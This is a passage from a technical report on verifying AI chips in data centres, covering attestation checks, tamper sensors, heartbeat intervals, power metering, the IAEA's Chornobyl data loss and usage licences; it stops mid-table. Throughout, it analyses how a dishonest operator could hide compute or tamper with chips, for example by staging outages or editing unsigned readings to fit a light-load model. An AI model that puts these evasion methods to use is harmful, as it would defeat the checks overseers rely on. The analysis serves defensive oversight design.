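| Chip moved to another machine | A new server, new neighbors and new switch links | Partly: the signed result can list the switch links |

### Firmware, counters and restarts

An unknown measurement is easy to spot, but the overseer still has to work out whether it comes from a new Nvidia update or from firmware that got past secure boot. Comparing chips can help. If 3,000 chips start reporting the same new hash overnight, the operator has probably installed an update. A hash that only one chip reports is worth investigating, although a memory repair like the one on some Hopper GPUs could explain it.

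Rolled-back firmware can pass the hash check if the old version is still among the reference values, but its version number will be lower than in the last report. A lower number doesn't prove an attack, because operators go back to older versions when an update causes crashes. The overseer would want to know whether the operator gave notice and whether the old version has a known security hole.

A falling boot count is harder to explain innocently. If the counter is inside the chip and can only go up, a drop from 44 to 12 means the counter has failed, someone has reset it, or the report came from different hardware using the same key.

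A boot count that rises too fast is more common and less serious. Suppose a chip reports 41 boots on Monday and 44 on Friday, but the operator's maintenance log shows only one restart. Crashes could account for the other two. The overseer can check whether other chips restarted at the same time. A power failure usually affects a whole rack, while someone working on one chip would restart only that chip or its server. The overseer can also check uptime. A chip that reported 90 days of uptime on Monday and reports two days on Friday must have restarted around Wednesday, and one whose uptime grew by nine days in a week has a faulty or falsified clock.

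When someone moves a chip to another server, the chip's key stays the same, but the new server has a different TPM and network address, and the chip's switch links change. Technicians also move GPUs for ordinary reasons, such as replacing a failed server. A repair record that names both servers would explain the change, and the old server's reports should show an empty slot or a replacement GPU from the same date.

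### Readings that do not fit together

Anti-tamper sensors can monitor supply voltage, temperature or the clock signal that sets a chip's pace. *NonSense* (2026), a study of such sensors, describes clock monitors that can detect missing pulses, long inactivity or a change in frequency. If someone disables a sensor, its readings may stop, or they may continue but look wrong. A working thermometer's readings usually vary slightly even under a steady load, so a reading of exactly 61.0 degrees for a week suggests that the sensor is broken, disconnected or reporting invented numbers. Readings that repeat the previous day's digit for digit are also suspicious. However, some sensors round their output heavily, so the overseer needs to know how a healthy one behaves before judging its readings too regular.

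Other readings can't all be correct at once. A chip that averages 500 watts for an hour uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours. If its energy total rises by only 0.1 kilowatt-hours, either the power readings or the total must be wrong. Heat provides a similar check. Suppose chips in a rack run 42 degrees hotter than their coolant when they draw 700 watts. At 100 watts the difference should be about six degrees, because the temperature rise is roughly proportional to power. A chip that reports 100 watts but is still 42 degrees hotter than its coolant is either poorly cooled or drawing far more power than it reports.

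These checks are most useful against suppressed usage counts. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tampering with a meter could let a chip compute beyond its licensed capacity, because the record would show too little use. They write that a meter could track quantities such as energy, clock cycles and the data a chip exchanges with other chips. Someone who lowers only one of these leaves a mismatch with the others. But a careful operator would edit all the unsigned readings together to fit a model of a chip at light load. The overseer would then need a measurement the operator doesn't control, such as the utility's electricity meter.

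### Comparing a chip with its past and its neighbors

Many readings are suspicious only when compared with those from other chips. Chipmakers already use such comparisons to find counterfeits. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes tests that compare the spread of leakage currents, signal timing and threshold voltages across chips. Those tests take place under controlled conditions in a factory or laboratory. An overseer would have to rely on power and temperature readings from chips running different jobs in different parts of a building.

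The overseer can remove some of that variation by recording how hot each chip runs at a given power and comparing new readings with that chip's earlier ones. A slow rise over several months suggests dust or aging thermal paste. A sudden shift after a restart suggests that someone removed the cooler and put it back, whether for maintenance or to reach the silicon. Changes in the rate of memory errors are harder to interpret, because chips can also start failing without tampering.

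Comparing a chip with its neighbors helps identify changes that affect the whole rack. On a hot day every chip in the rack runs warmer, so a five-degree rise shared by the neighbors is unremarkable. If only one chip warms, the weather can't be the reason. The comparison can also reveal a chip that an operator altered before enrollment, since its own history would show no change. If an operator altered every chip in a rack after enrollment, none would stand out from its neighbors, but each would differ from its own past.

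Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already has some of the tools for this. According to Nvidia, customers can group machines by type and location, plot several readings for one machine over a chosen period, and review alerts that have cleared. They can also mute a type of alert, though only for the whole fleet. That is sensible for a maintenance team that gets too many alerts about low disk space, but an overseer should run its own comparisons on the underlying data.

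Large fleets make false alarms unavoidable. If a reading follows a bell curve and the overseer flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average, about 0.27 percent of healthy chips will be flagged. In a fleet of 10,000, that is about 27 chips at every comparison. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations produces, on average, less than one false alarm per hundred comparisons of the whole fleet, but the overseer will then miss smaller real changes. Actual readings also have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, because fans fail and pumps clog. Nobody appears to have published false alarm rates for detecting tampering this way in a fleet of AI chips.

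### Checking reported use against the electricity meter

Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, each rated at 700 watts, and all of them are running at full power. Nine thousand report this accurately, but the other 1,000 report idling at 100 watts, perhaps because the operator wants to hide a training run. The reported total is 6.4 megawatts, which is 0.6 megawatts less than the 7.0 the chips draw.

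An electricity meter also records everything else that uses power. Assume a server has eight chips, its other parts draw 2.8 kilowatts whatever the chips are doing, and cooling and electrical losses add 20 percent to the site's total. The gap then looks very different depending on where the meter is.

| What the meter covers | Expected from the reports | Actual reading | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
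| One server full of misreporting chips | 3.6 kW | 8.4 kW | 133% |
| All computing equipment | 9.9 MW | 10.5 MW | 6% |
| The whole site | 11.9 MW | 12.6 MW | 6% |

A meter on each server or rack would make the deception obvious if the misreporting chips were grouped together, but the operator usually owns those meters and could falsify their readings too. The utility's meter is more independent, and Ansari notes that sites already meter their power. A 6 percent excess is well above the error of a good meter, so measuring a site's power use is easier than predicting what an honest site would have used.

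Changes in cooling alone could hide the gap. If cooling and electrical losses add 15 percent to the computing equipment's power draw on a cool day and 25 percent on a hot one, the tampered site would draw 12.1 megawatts on the cool day. That is less than the 12.4 megawatts an honest site with the same reports would draw on the hot day. An overseer who compared the monthly bill with a yearly average might therefore notice nothing. A separate meter for the computing equipment would work better, as would hourly readings alongside weather and cooling records.

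The power used by other server parts is also uncertain. An error of 0.48 kilowatts per server, about 17 percent of the assumed figure, would add up to 0.6 megawatts across 1,250 servers. The power used by processors, storage and fans can easily vary by that much as the workload changes. Errors in the chips' own power sensors matter mainly if they are all in the same direction. If a flaw in that chip model's sensors made every chip under-report by 5 percent, the total would be off by more than 0.3 megawatts, half the gap. If each chip instead had its own random error of that size, the errors would mostly cancel and the total would be off by a few kilowatts.

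The overseer could reduce these uncertainties by calibrating the site. With inspectors present, the operator could idle all the chips for an hour and then run them at full power, while the overseer recorded how much the site's consumption rose. After that, the overseer could compare changes in reported power and site consumption, as well as totals. In this example, each extra megawatt that the chips report should raise the site's consumption by about 1.2 megawatts. If consumption repeatedly rises with no matching rise in the reports, something unreported is using power.

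Under these assumptions, site metering would probably reveal the 1,000 chips if the overseer had calibrated hourly data, but probably not if it had only monthly bills. Running the hidden work for eight hours a day would cut the average gap to 0.2 megawatts, although hourly data would still show the full gap during those hours. A hundred misreporting chips would cause an excess of only 0.6 percent, which ordinary variation would hide at almost any site. On-site generators could also hide some of the power use, because their output may not pass through the utility's meter.

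Even a clear excess would not show which chips were responsible or what they were computing, and a row of unregistered servers could produce the same excess. Ansari points out that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives false positive rates for detecting training from power use. The overseer has the easier task of showing only that the reports and the meter disagree, but it still needs error estimates from real sites before it can accuse anyone.

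### Sensing physical change from inside

Electricity meters and usage counts reveal little about an opened package or a wire soldered to a board. One established defense is to surround the device with a fine mesh of conductors and measure its resistance, which changes when someone breaks the mesh. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests spreading independent sensors around a device so that an attacker cannot defeat them all at a single point. O'Gara and colleagues mention filling an enclosure with radio waves and monitoring changes in how they reflect. Because such enclosures are expensive and hard to cool, several research groups have tried to use circuits inside the chip to detect tampering.

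**Electrical impedance.** The wires, capacitors and metal layers that carry power to a chip resist changes in current, and the amount of resistance depends on how fast the current changes. This property is called impedance. Adding a wire or removing a capacitor alters it slightly. To measure it, one circuit on the chip draws current in pulses at a chosen frequency, while another measures how much the supply voltage drops:

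impedance ≈ change in voltage ÷ change in current

Repeating this at many frequencies produces a curve that acts as a fingerprint of the chip and its board.

*ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2023) tested the idea on small commercial boards. Each had a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture, so the researchers could add the sensor without building a new chip. They scanned each board 105 times before tampering and 105 times after, at 152 frequencies and room temperature. Two sets of scans of the same untouched board differed by at most 1.67 milliohms, a measure of normal variation.

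| Change | Largest shift in average impedance | Multiple of normal variation |
|---|---|---|
| Three larger capacitors removed | 3.83 mΩ | 2.3 |
| Eight smaller capacitors removed | 5.95 mΩ | 3.6 |
| Oscilloscope probe attached | 6.05 mΩ | 3.6 |
| Electromagnetic probe held near the chip | 13.65 mΩ | 8.2 |
| Package partly polished away | 18.49 mΩ | 11 |
| Resistor added to the power supply | 52.08 mΩ | 31 |

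The nearby probe's effect is the most surprising result, since the probe did not touch the board. For most of these changes, the researchers also compared the full spread of the readings and found one threshold that separated all the tampered boards from all the untouched ones. They excluded the oscilloscope test from that comparison because small probe movements made its results hard to repeat. They chose the threshold after seeing the data, which came from only a few boards, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method would fail in a large fleet. Mosavirik and colleagues call the work a first step, not a complete or error-free solution.

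The sensor works only while the chip has power, so it cannot record an attack on an unplugged board, though it may detect the change once power returns. Mosavirik and colleagues argue that even replacing a part with an identical one would leave a different curve, because the solder and small imperfections in the part would differ. They did not test this. Each separate power supply on a board also needs its own sensor, since a sensor on one supply can miss a change to another.

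Mosavirik and Tajik's *BackMon* applied the method to a newer chip and a more relevant attack. Large processors usually sit face down in their packages, with the back of the silicon under the cooler, so an attacker who wants to read signals with a laser may need only to remove the cooler. The researchers switched off the fan, then removed the fan, the heatsink and finally the metal heat spreader, taking 110 scans at each stage. They repeated the experiment at −5, 5, 25 and 45°C. Every stage was distinguishable from the untouched chip at all four temperatures, but the difference was smaller when the chip was warmer, which is a concern for AI chips because they run hot. The researchers did not test an attack that thinned the chip because they had no machine for polishing silicon. In a data center, ordinary maintenance of the cooling system might also set off such a sensor.

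In *ChipletQuake*, Monfared, Safa and Tajik (2025) used the test hardware closest to an AI accelerator. It was a high-end FPGA with three programmable dies (separate pieces of silicon) and stacked memory, all joined by a layer of wiring called an interposer. Nvidia's H100 also combines a processor and stacked memory on an interposer. A sensor on one die measured impedance changes caused by its neighbors. It distinguished 129 interposer connections from 133, and it detected a rearranged circuit on a more distant die and a hidden malicious circuit designed to leak an encryption key.

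The design also suits remote attestation. For each test, the verifier picks a random combination of frequencies, sensors and current-drawing circuits, so an operator cannot just replay an old answer. But Monfared and colleagues made all of these changes by reprogramming the FPGA, without cutting into the interposer or attaching a probe to it. They showed that the measurements differed by more than a standard statistical threshold, but gave no detection or false-alarm rates across many devices.

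AI chips already have temperature sensors, so temperature is an attractive way to check a package for tampering. In *Using Embedded Temperature Sensors to Detect Package Tampering* (2025), Chancel, Toulemont and colleagues measured how fast six microcontrollers (small, simple computers on a chip) warmed up in the first fraction of a second after power-on. After a professional laboratory opened the back of each package, which also removed a metal plate that carried heat away, the chips warmed 1.8 to 5.3 times as fast. Opening the front made almost no difference.

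The experiment also shows why each chip needs its own baseline. One intact chip's normal range reached 4.5 degrees per second, while one opened chip averaged only 4.1. A single limit for all six chips would have misjudged one of these two. With individual limits, Chancel and colleagues calculated that an opened chip had at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing, assuming that the readings followed a bell curve. The method still worked when they varied the room temperature from 15 to 45°C. But they made some opened chips pass by interfering with the heat measurement, and expect a more accurate thermometer to make that harder.

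**Signal delay.** Signals take slightly different times to cross different chips, even chips of the same design. A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses these differences to give each chip its own answers to a set of challenges. Kong, Koushanfar and colleagues (2014), in *PUFatt*, built one from two copies of a processor's arithmetic circuit. Both copies add the same numbers, and each bit of the answer depends on which copy finishes first.

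In their protocol, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the device repeatedly combines samples of its memory with answers from the PUF. The verifier repeats the calculation using a model of the chip's delays, and accepts the result only if it is correct and arrives within a time limit. Another computer doing the work would have to fetch PUF answers from the original chip and should run out of time. Speeding up the chip's clock to gain time should also fail, because the circuit would record its answers before the signals had settled.

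In simulations with a million challenges, 35.9 percent of the raw answer bits differed between two chips, and 11.3 percent differed on the same chip when the temperature and voltage varied. In a physical test on two older FPGAs, the difference between chips was 18.8 percent and the variation within one chip was 18.6 percent, so the raw answers barely distinguished them. A later scrambling step raised the difference between chips to 41.3 percent, but it works only if error correction has already removed the noise, and correcting that much noise might also remove the difference between the chips. Kong and colleagues assumed that physical changes to the device would change the PUF's answers, but did not test this by opening or rewiring one.

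None of these experiments used an AI accelerator, and apparently no other published experiment has either. O'Gara and colleagues also report that anti-tamper techniques have not been tested extensively on high-performance AI chips, and they suggest starting with FPGAs if chip designers will not cooperate. The microcontrollers in the heat experiment used 145 milliwatts at rest. A 700-watt accelerator uses nearly 5,000 times as much at full load, and its power use can change sharply during a job.

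Impedance would also be harder to measure. If a chip's current can jump by 300 amperes and its supply voltage must not move by more than 50 millivolts, the impedance has to stay below about 0.17 milliohms, at least at the frequencies of such jumps. The instrument in *ImpedanceVerif* had a resolution of one milliohm, so a sensor for an accelerator would need much finer resolution or much larger test currents. It might also have to run while the chip was idle to avoid noise from the chip's work. An accelerator's circuits are fixed at the factory, so it could not be reprogrammed to add a sensor, as an FPGA can. Chipmakers would have to design one in or find a way to use the voltage and temperature sensors they already have.

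### Tampering that leaves no trace

Some attacks, such as recording a chip's power use or radio emissions while it works, would change nothing in today's reports. The impedance experiments suggest that a future chip might detect a nearby probe, but current accelerators do not report this.

While the chip is offline, an attacker can also alter a circuit without changing the signed measurements. If the new circuit used little power and the cooler went back on properly, the power and temperature readings might still match the chip's history. Comparing a chip with its past or its neighbors would not expose a flaw built in at the factory either, because the chip would have no untampered past and its neighbors might share the flaw.

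Code inserted into running firmware also escapes the measurements taken at startup, and a restart might remove it along with the evidence.

Altering a circuit is the only one of these attacks that has to interrupt the chip's reports, and the overseer may see no other sign of the attack.

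## Setting a check-in interval and reading a missed check-in

A chip that checks in once a week could spend five days in a laboratory and still report on time. The overseer therefore has to set an interval shorter than the fastest attack it wants to detect.

### How devices can record each other's absence

Absence detection comes from research on wireless sensors and other small networked devices, which are often left where a stranger could pick them up. *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) combined it with remote attestation. The name stands for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks and is unrelated to the US defense research agency.

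To reach the circuits inside a chip, an attacker has to remove the packaging and often some of the layers beneath it. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that a device has to be detached for several hours to weeks. Some attacks can continue after the device is running again. For example, an attacker can touch fine probes to a chip's internal wires while it works, but has to switch the chip off first to expose the wires.

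In their protocol, each device has its own signing key and a clock roughly synchronized with the others. At fixed intervals, it signs the current time and sends the signed message, called a heartbeat, to its neighbors. They pass it on until every device has a copy, and each device records which heartbeats arrived on time. The verifier collects these records later. If a device's heartbeat is missing, the device was offline or out of contact at that time.

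An attacker who extracts a device's key could use it to sign the heartbeats that the device missed. This wouldn't hide the absence, because the other devices have already recorded it and don't accept old heartbeats.

If the records are complete, no device was away long enough for a physical attack. A missing record does not prove an attack, since a device can break down or a message can get lost. Ibrahim and colleagues accept these false alarms because their priority is never to miss an attack.

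### Calculating the interval

Ibrahim and colleagues require the interval between heartbeats, t_hb, to satisfy this condition:

2·t_acc < t_hb < T_cap − t_acc − δ_t

The last column of the table gives assumed values for an example with a minimum tamper time of six hours.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T_cap | Minimum tamper time, the shortest time an attacker needs the device offline | 360 minutes |
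| δ_t | Largest difference between any two clocks | 1 minute |
| t_tx | Longest time a message takes to arrive | 4 minutes |
| t_acc | How long a receiver waits for a heartbeat, equal to δ_t + t_tx | 5 minutes |
| t_hb | Interval between heartbeats | More than 10 and less than 354 minutes |

The lower limit keeps the waiting period for one check-in from running into the next. The upper limit, 5 hours and 54 minutes, allows for the worst-case timing. Suppose check-ins are due at noon and 5:54 p.m. A chip whose clock is a minute fast reports at 11:59 and immediately goes offline. The overseer will accept its next report until 5:59, allowing one minute for clock error and four for delivery. The chip can therefore be away for exactly six hours without missing a check-in, which is just long enough for the attack. In general, the longest absence that can go unnoticed is the check-in interval plus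 twice the allowed clock error plus the allowed delivery time (t_hb + 2·δ_t + t_tx).

Ibrahim and colleagues count every missed heartbeat. An overseer of a large fleet would probably want to ignore an occasional one, but this gives an attacker more time. If the overseer tolerates m missed check-ins in a row, the longest unnoticed absence becomes (m + 1)·t_hb + 2·δ_t + t_tx. To keep this below six hours, the interval has to be shorter:

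| Missed check-ins tolerated in a row | Interval must be shorter than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 h 54 min |
| 1 | 2 h 57 min |
| 2 | 1 h 58 min |
| 3 | 1 h 28 min |
| 5 | 59 min |

Raising an alarm only after two missed check-ins in a row can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose 10,000 chips check in every hour and ordinary network trouble blocks one check-in in 10,000. The overseer would see about 24 missed check-ins a day. If the failures were independent, two in a row from the same chip would happen less than once a year on average. The true number would be higher because real failures are not independent. A broken cable, for example, blocks every check-in until someone replaces it. But most of the remaining alarms would be about faults that somebody has to fix anyway.

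Spina and colleagues recommend waiting for twice the reporting interval before treating a silent machine as failed, which allows for one missed report. If tampering takes at least six hours, the interval would have to be less than three hours. They also want each machine to publish its reporting interval, so that an overseer would notice if an operator lengthened it.

An overseer should stay well below these limits, because at the limit the alarm comes just as the attacker could be finishing. Hourly check-ins with one tolerated miss would raise the alarm no later than 2 hours and 6 minutes after the chip was last online. That leaves almost four hours to call the operator before a six-hour attack could succeed. The schedule would still work if attackers found a way to finish in three hours.

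Checking in every second would probably add little, because an overseer has hours to judge a missed check-in. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (2026) tested failure detectors, programs that use missing heartbeats to decide whether a computer has crashed, on recordings of real network traffic. Sending 100 heartbeats a second instead of 10 made the detectors more accurate mainly when they had to detect a crash within a small fraction of a second. The advantage disappeared when they had longer to decide.

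The small devices in this research send heartbeats partly because full attestation is slow for them. In one test in *slimIoT* (Ammar, Washha and colleagues, 2018), a microcontroller needed almost ten seconds to compute a keyed hash of 128 kilobytes of memory. A data center chip could send an attested report at each check-in instead. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could easily miss a six-hour absence at its default of one attested report a day, but its shortest interval, five minutes, would be more than enough to detect one.

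### Shutting out a device that misses a heartbeat

In the 2016 protocol, each device's heartbeat has to reach every other device, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of devices. With 10,000 devices, that is about 100 million deliveries per round. One lost heartbeat can also cast doubt on the whole network, because in the most efficient version the verifier learns only whether any device was absent, not which one.

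*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a design with less overhead. One device, the leader, creates a new secret in each period and passes it to its neighbors, which pass it on. To receive the new secret, a device must prove it knows the current one. A device that misses a period cannot obtain any later secret, and the others stop communicating with it.

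Each device needs only about three messages per period: an announcement, a request and a reply. The total is therefore proportional to the number of devices, or roughly 30,000 messages for 10,000 devices. In simulations of tree-shaped networks, a new secret reached 500,000 devices in less than 2.3 seconds.

The period can be at most half the minimum tamper time, which is three hours in the example. This is because each device stores two secrets, one for the current period and one for the next. An attack that starts in period 5 might yield the secrets for periods 5 and 6. If the attack takes at least two full periods, it ends no earlier than period 7, when both secrets are useless.

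If the leader fails, the remaining devices elect a new one. The verifier can tell whether any device has been compromised as long as at least one is untouched. To identify the compromised devices, it needs more than half of the network to be untouched.

This strictness makes mistakes serious. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer simulated wireless devices moving at random around a square kilometer, with a new secret every two and a half minutes. With 60 devices, the network ran for an average of 2.4 days before it wrongly shut one out. With more than 90 devices, which came within range of each other more often, it ran for weeks. Cables in a data center should be much more reliable than these radio links, but a large data center has many more devices that could lose contact.

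Ammar and colleagues made it easier to recover from a lost message. In their protocol, the verifier releases a series of keys, and a device that misses one can calculate it from the next one. In the worst of their simulations with 50 devices, seven missed a key and five of them recovered. A device still cannot rejoin if it is out of contact for longer.

If other chips refused to exchange data with an AI chip that missed a check-in, that chip would be of little use in a large training run, but it could still run a smaller model alone. An expiring usage license would affect both kinds of work. With either penalty, there would need to be a way to restore access to a chip that missed a check-in because of a loose cable, or the overseer would have to send someone to enroll it again.

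An overseer could also respond to a missed check-in by contacting the chip more often. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin et al., 2024) reviews 40 protocols for attesting groups of devices. In one of them, HolA, a missed attestation starts a series of heartbeats that continue until the device answers or has been away for the minimum tamper time. With hourly check-ins, a chip that misses one may have been offline for a few minutes or for almost two hours. Requests sent every minute after the miss would show when the chip came back and so narrow the estimate of how long it was offline.

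Ahmadi and colleagues also note that some protocols classify a silent device as compromised, while others put it in a separate category. Spina and colleagues record silence as a failure. That makes sense for cloud customers, who can move their work to another machine and lose little if the suspicion was wrong. An overseer should record silence separately from a failed check, because silence is much more ambiguous.

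### When the operator controls the power

These protocols protect a network's owner from outsiders who capture some of the devices. Several of the protocols' assumptions don't hold in chip oversight, where the likely attacker owns the building that houses the chips.

Ibrahim and colleagues consider it impossible to detect an attacker who captures every device, because no untouched device is left to keep an honest record. An operator could be such an attacker, since it has every chip at its site. The overseer can solve this by having each chip report directly to a server elsewhere that keeps the record and uses its own clock. This also needs only one report per chip, so the number of messages is no longer a problem.

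If a site loses its connection to a distant server, the server stops receiving heartbeats from all the chips at once. The chips could keep recording each other's heartbeats during the outage and send the records afterward. After a two-hour outage, the records would be good evidence, because an operator who needs six hours to extract a key could not have forged them. After two months, they would be much weaker evidence, because the operator could have extracted the keys of many chips and rewritten their records.

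Both the 2016 and 2017 protocols deal only with attacks that take a device offline. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude attacks that record a working chip's power use or radio emissions because, they argue, someone would probably notice the bulky equipment. But nobody would object to that equipment in the operator's own building.

Ibrahim and colleagues assume that the attacker wants to stay hidden and therefore won't disrupt the network. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer allow for an attacker who jams signals or cuts wires, because that would only make the affected devices look compromised. But an operator doesn't have to hide an outage if it can give an innocent reason for it.

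Suppose an operator switches off 50 servers containing 400 chips for ten hours and blames a failed cooling pump. The operator sends one chip to a laboratory while the other 399 sit idle. All 400 miss the same check-ins and return together, so an overseer who compared neighboring chips would see what looks like an ordinary power or cooling failure.

The calculation depends on a **known minimum tamper time**, and nobody appears to have published one for an AI accelerator. The estimate of hours to weeks is for attacks that open a chip. Attaching a device to the circuit board could take much less time, so the overseer has to decide which attacks the interval should cover. The estimate would also need regular updates as equipment improves.

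An attacker might also split the work across several outages. In the heat experiments on microcontrollers, the chips still worked after a laboratory had opened their packages. An operator might therefore open a package during one outage, return the chip to service, and work on its circuits during another. Each absence could be shorter than six hours, and the interval condition applies to each one separately. This would be harder with an accelerator, which can't run at full load without its cooler, but the overseer can't rule it out.

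A chip that leaves the factory with a clean enrollment record may spend weeks without power, in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone installs it. It can't check in during that time, so the overseer would need tamper-evident seals on the packaging or a fresh inspection on arrival to detect tampering.

### Making outages less useful to an attacker

A downtime budget can limit staged outages by capping the total time each chip may be offline before the overseer asks for more than an explanation. If tampering takes at least six hours, the cap might be four hours. Three two-hour outages would then exceed it, even though none was long enough for an attack. Restoring the budget only after someone has examined the chip would be safer than resetting it every quarter, which would let a patient operator use four hours in March and another four in April.

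Honest operators would often exceed such a budget, because replacing a faulty board or waiting for a part can take days. Suppose 2 percent of a site's 1,250 servers, or 25, need a long repair each month. That is probably too many to inspect every time. If inspectors examined five of the 25 at random, an operator who tampered with one server a month would have a 20 percent chance of being caught each month and a 93 percent chance over a year. This assumes that inspectors always recognize tampering in the servers they examine, which nobody has shown for AI accelerators.

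The overseer could also require operators to announce maintenance in advance, naming the servers, the work and the expected duration, so that unannounced outages stand out more. But an announcement gives a dishonest operator an approved time to open a chip. To prevent this, the overseer could approve only short maintenance periods where the work allows, or require a camera or a witness for longer ones. It could also choose some of the dates itself. Chips that need major repairs could go to a repair center the overseer trusts and get a new baseline there.

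When a chip returns after a missed check-in, it should have to complete a full new attestation, as Spina and colleagues require after every reboot. That would reveal changed firmware, but not a rewired circuit. It also wouldn't reveal that an attacker had copied the signing key, because the chip would still sign correctly.

The right response to a missed check-in depends on how long the chip was silent. After twenty minutes, a full attestation is probably enough, provided the chip has not used up its downtime budget. After twenty hours, the overseer should treat the chip's physical condition as unknown until it has other evidence, such as an inspection, an undamaged seal, or the heat and power tests from the chip's enrollment. How likely tampering is after a given silence depends on how often chips fail for innocent reasons and on the overseer's other information.

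### The loss of monitoring data from Chornobyl

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to interpret missing data of this kind. It monitors nuclear material around the world with cameras and other unattended equipment, much of which sends data to its headquarters in Vienna. Russian forces took control of Ukraine's Chornobyl nuclear site on February 24, 2022, and the monitoring data stopped on February 27 (Kraev, 2022, *IAEA Mission Restores Monitoring Functions At Chernobyl*). The agency announced the loss on March 8 (The Moscow Times, 2022, *IAEA Says Loses Contact With Chernobyl Nuclear Data Systems*).

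The next day, the IAEA's *Update 16* (2022) said that data had also stopped arriving from the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had taken in early March. Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants were still transmitting. The pattern suggested a connection with the occupation but could not show whether someone had cut the link on purpose or fighting had damaged it. The agency said only that the reason was "not immediately clear."

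The loss of data from Chornobyl had several possible innocent explanations, but the IAEA could not assume that the damage it knew about was the cause. The site's loss of outside electricity from March 9 to 14 cannot have started the problem, because the data had already stopped. Ukraine later reported a damaged server and a looted communications center, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022). That damage interrupted a different system, which measured radiation.

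The equipment at Chornobyl could store data on site when the connection failed, but the agency did not know how long the storage would last or whether the equipment was still working, and it could not visit to check. Russian forces left on March 31, and agency staff reached the site in late April, upgraded the equipment and set up satellite links. In early May, after a two-month interruption, the agency said that data from all its unattended systems there had been "fully recovered," as TASS's *IAEA says remote transfer of Chernobyl NPP monitoring data restored* (2022) reported. Even then, the IAEA stressed in *Update 75* (2022) that safeguards in Ukraine also required inspections in person.

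Zaporizhzhya stopped sending data to the IAEA again on May 30, this time for almost two weeks. The Ukrainian operator said its protected servers had kept all the data and sent it to the agency once the connection returned, according to Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022). The IAEA still downloaded the camera images from the missing days so that inspectors could check for any break in its record of the nuclear material. The connection failed again on June 25 and came back on July 1.

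The stored images made these gaps much less serious, because the agency could see afterward what had happened while the line was down. AI chips have no equivalent today. A chip without power records nothing, and its later report on a long absence is unreliable if someone may have extracted its key. For the same protection, an overseer would need a separate recorder at the site, such as a sealed camera with its own battery and storage. The recorder would have to keep working during a power cut, when an operator would have the best opportunity to remove a chip.

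## Using license renewal to make silence visible

An operator who misses a check-in loses nothing unless the overseer follows up. A usage license gives the operator a reason to stay in touch. It is a signed permission to use the chip for a limited time or a limited amount of computation, and in most proposals the chip slows down or stops when the license runs out. Anyone who wants to keep using the chip has to renew the license. If the renewals stop, the chip may be idle, lost or retired, or someone may be running it without permission.

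*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls these "operating licenses" and compares them to the product keys that unlock commercial software. A license that expires is also more dependable than an order to stop. The operator controls every message that reaches the chip and could block the order, as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. According to Ansari, off-switches built into AI chips still need research and development and have no working prototype.

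### A license delivered by firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version of license renewal that chipmakers could add to existing chips. Each license is a small signed file containing the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The example license allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

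1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its permanent memory for an unused license.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip ID and the license number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number so that nobody can use the license again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

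If the chip finds no valid license, it requests one and refuses to compute until it arrives.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow running time. An operator could make a license last longer by slowing the clock, but the chip would do less work per hour.

The chip has to record used licenses in memory that survives a power cut and that the operator cannot rewrite. It could burn a fuse for each license, but it may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. Licenses lasting just under seven days would need about 270 fuses over five years. With only 100 fuses, each license would have to last about 18 days.

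In 2024 Petrie estimated that chipmakers could deploy this design within a year, and thought the H100 probably had the necessary security features. The design would not withstand physical attacks on the chip. A flaw in one firmware release could also let operators avoid licensing indefinitely by never installing the next one.

### Spreading the enforcement across the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes hardware that would be harder to bypass, though nobody has built it. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks would each control an essential function of the chip, such as adding numbers or routing data. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

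Each block generates a random nonce and sends it to the license issuer through the owner's systems. If the issuer approves, it signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature and increases its usage allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the resulting errors make the whole chip useless.

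The blocks contain the issuer's public key but no secret that an attacker could extract. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100, so they would take up less than 1 percent of its area. According to Ansari, the weakness is that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them, so the design relies mainly on their number for security.

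The issuer would have to sign many licenses to cover all these blocks. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that even if chipmakers adopted one of these designs soon, older chips would keep working outside the scheme for a long time. Those chips would never request a license, so an overseer could learn nothing from their silence.

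### How long a chip could run after its last renewal

An operator who wanted to break off contact would do best to renew first. The chip could then use one full license and any others in storage:

longest running time = (stored licenses + 1) × running time per license

| Length of each license | Stored licenses | Longest running time | Total for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
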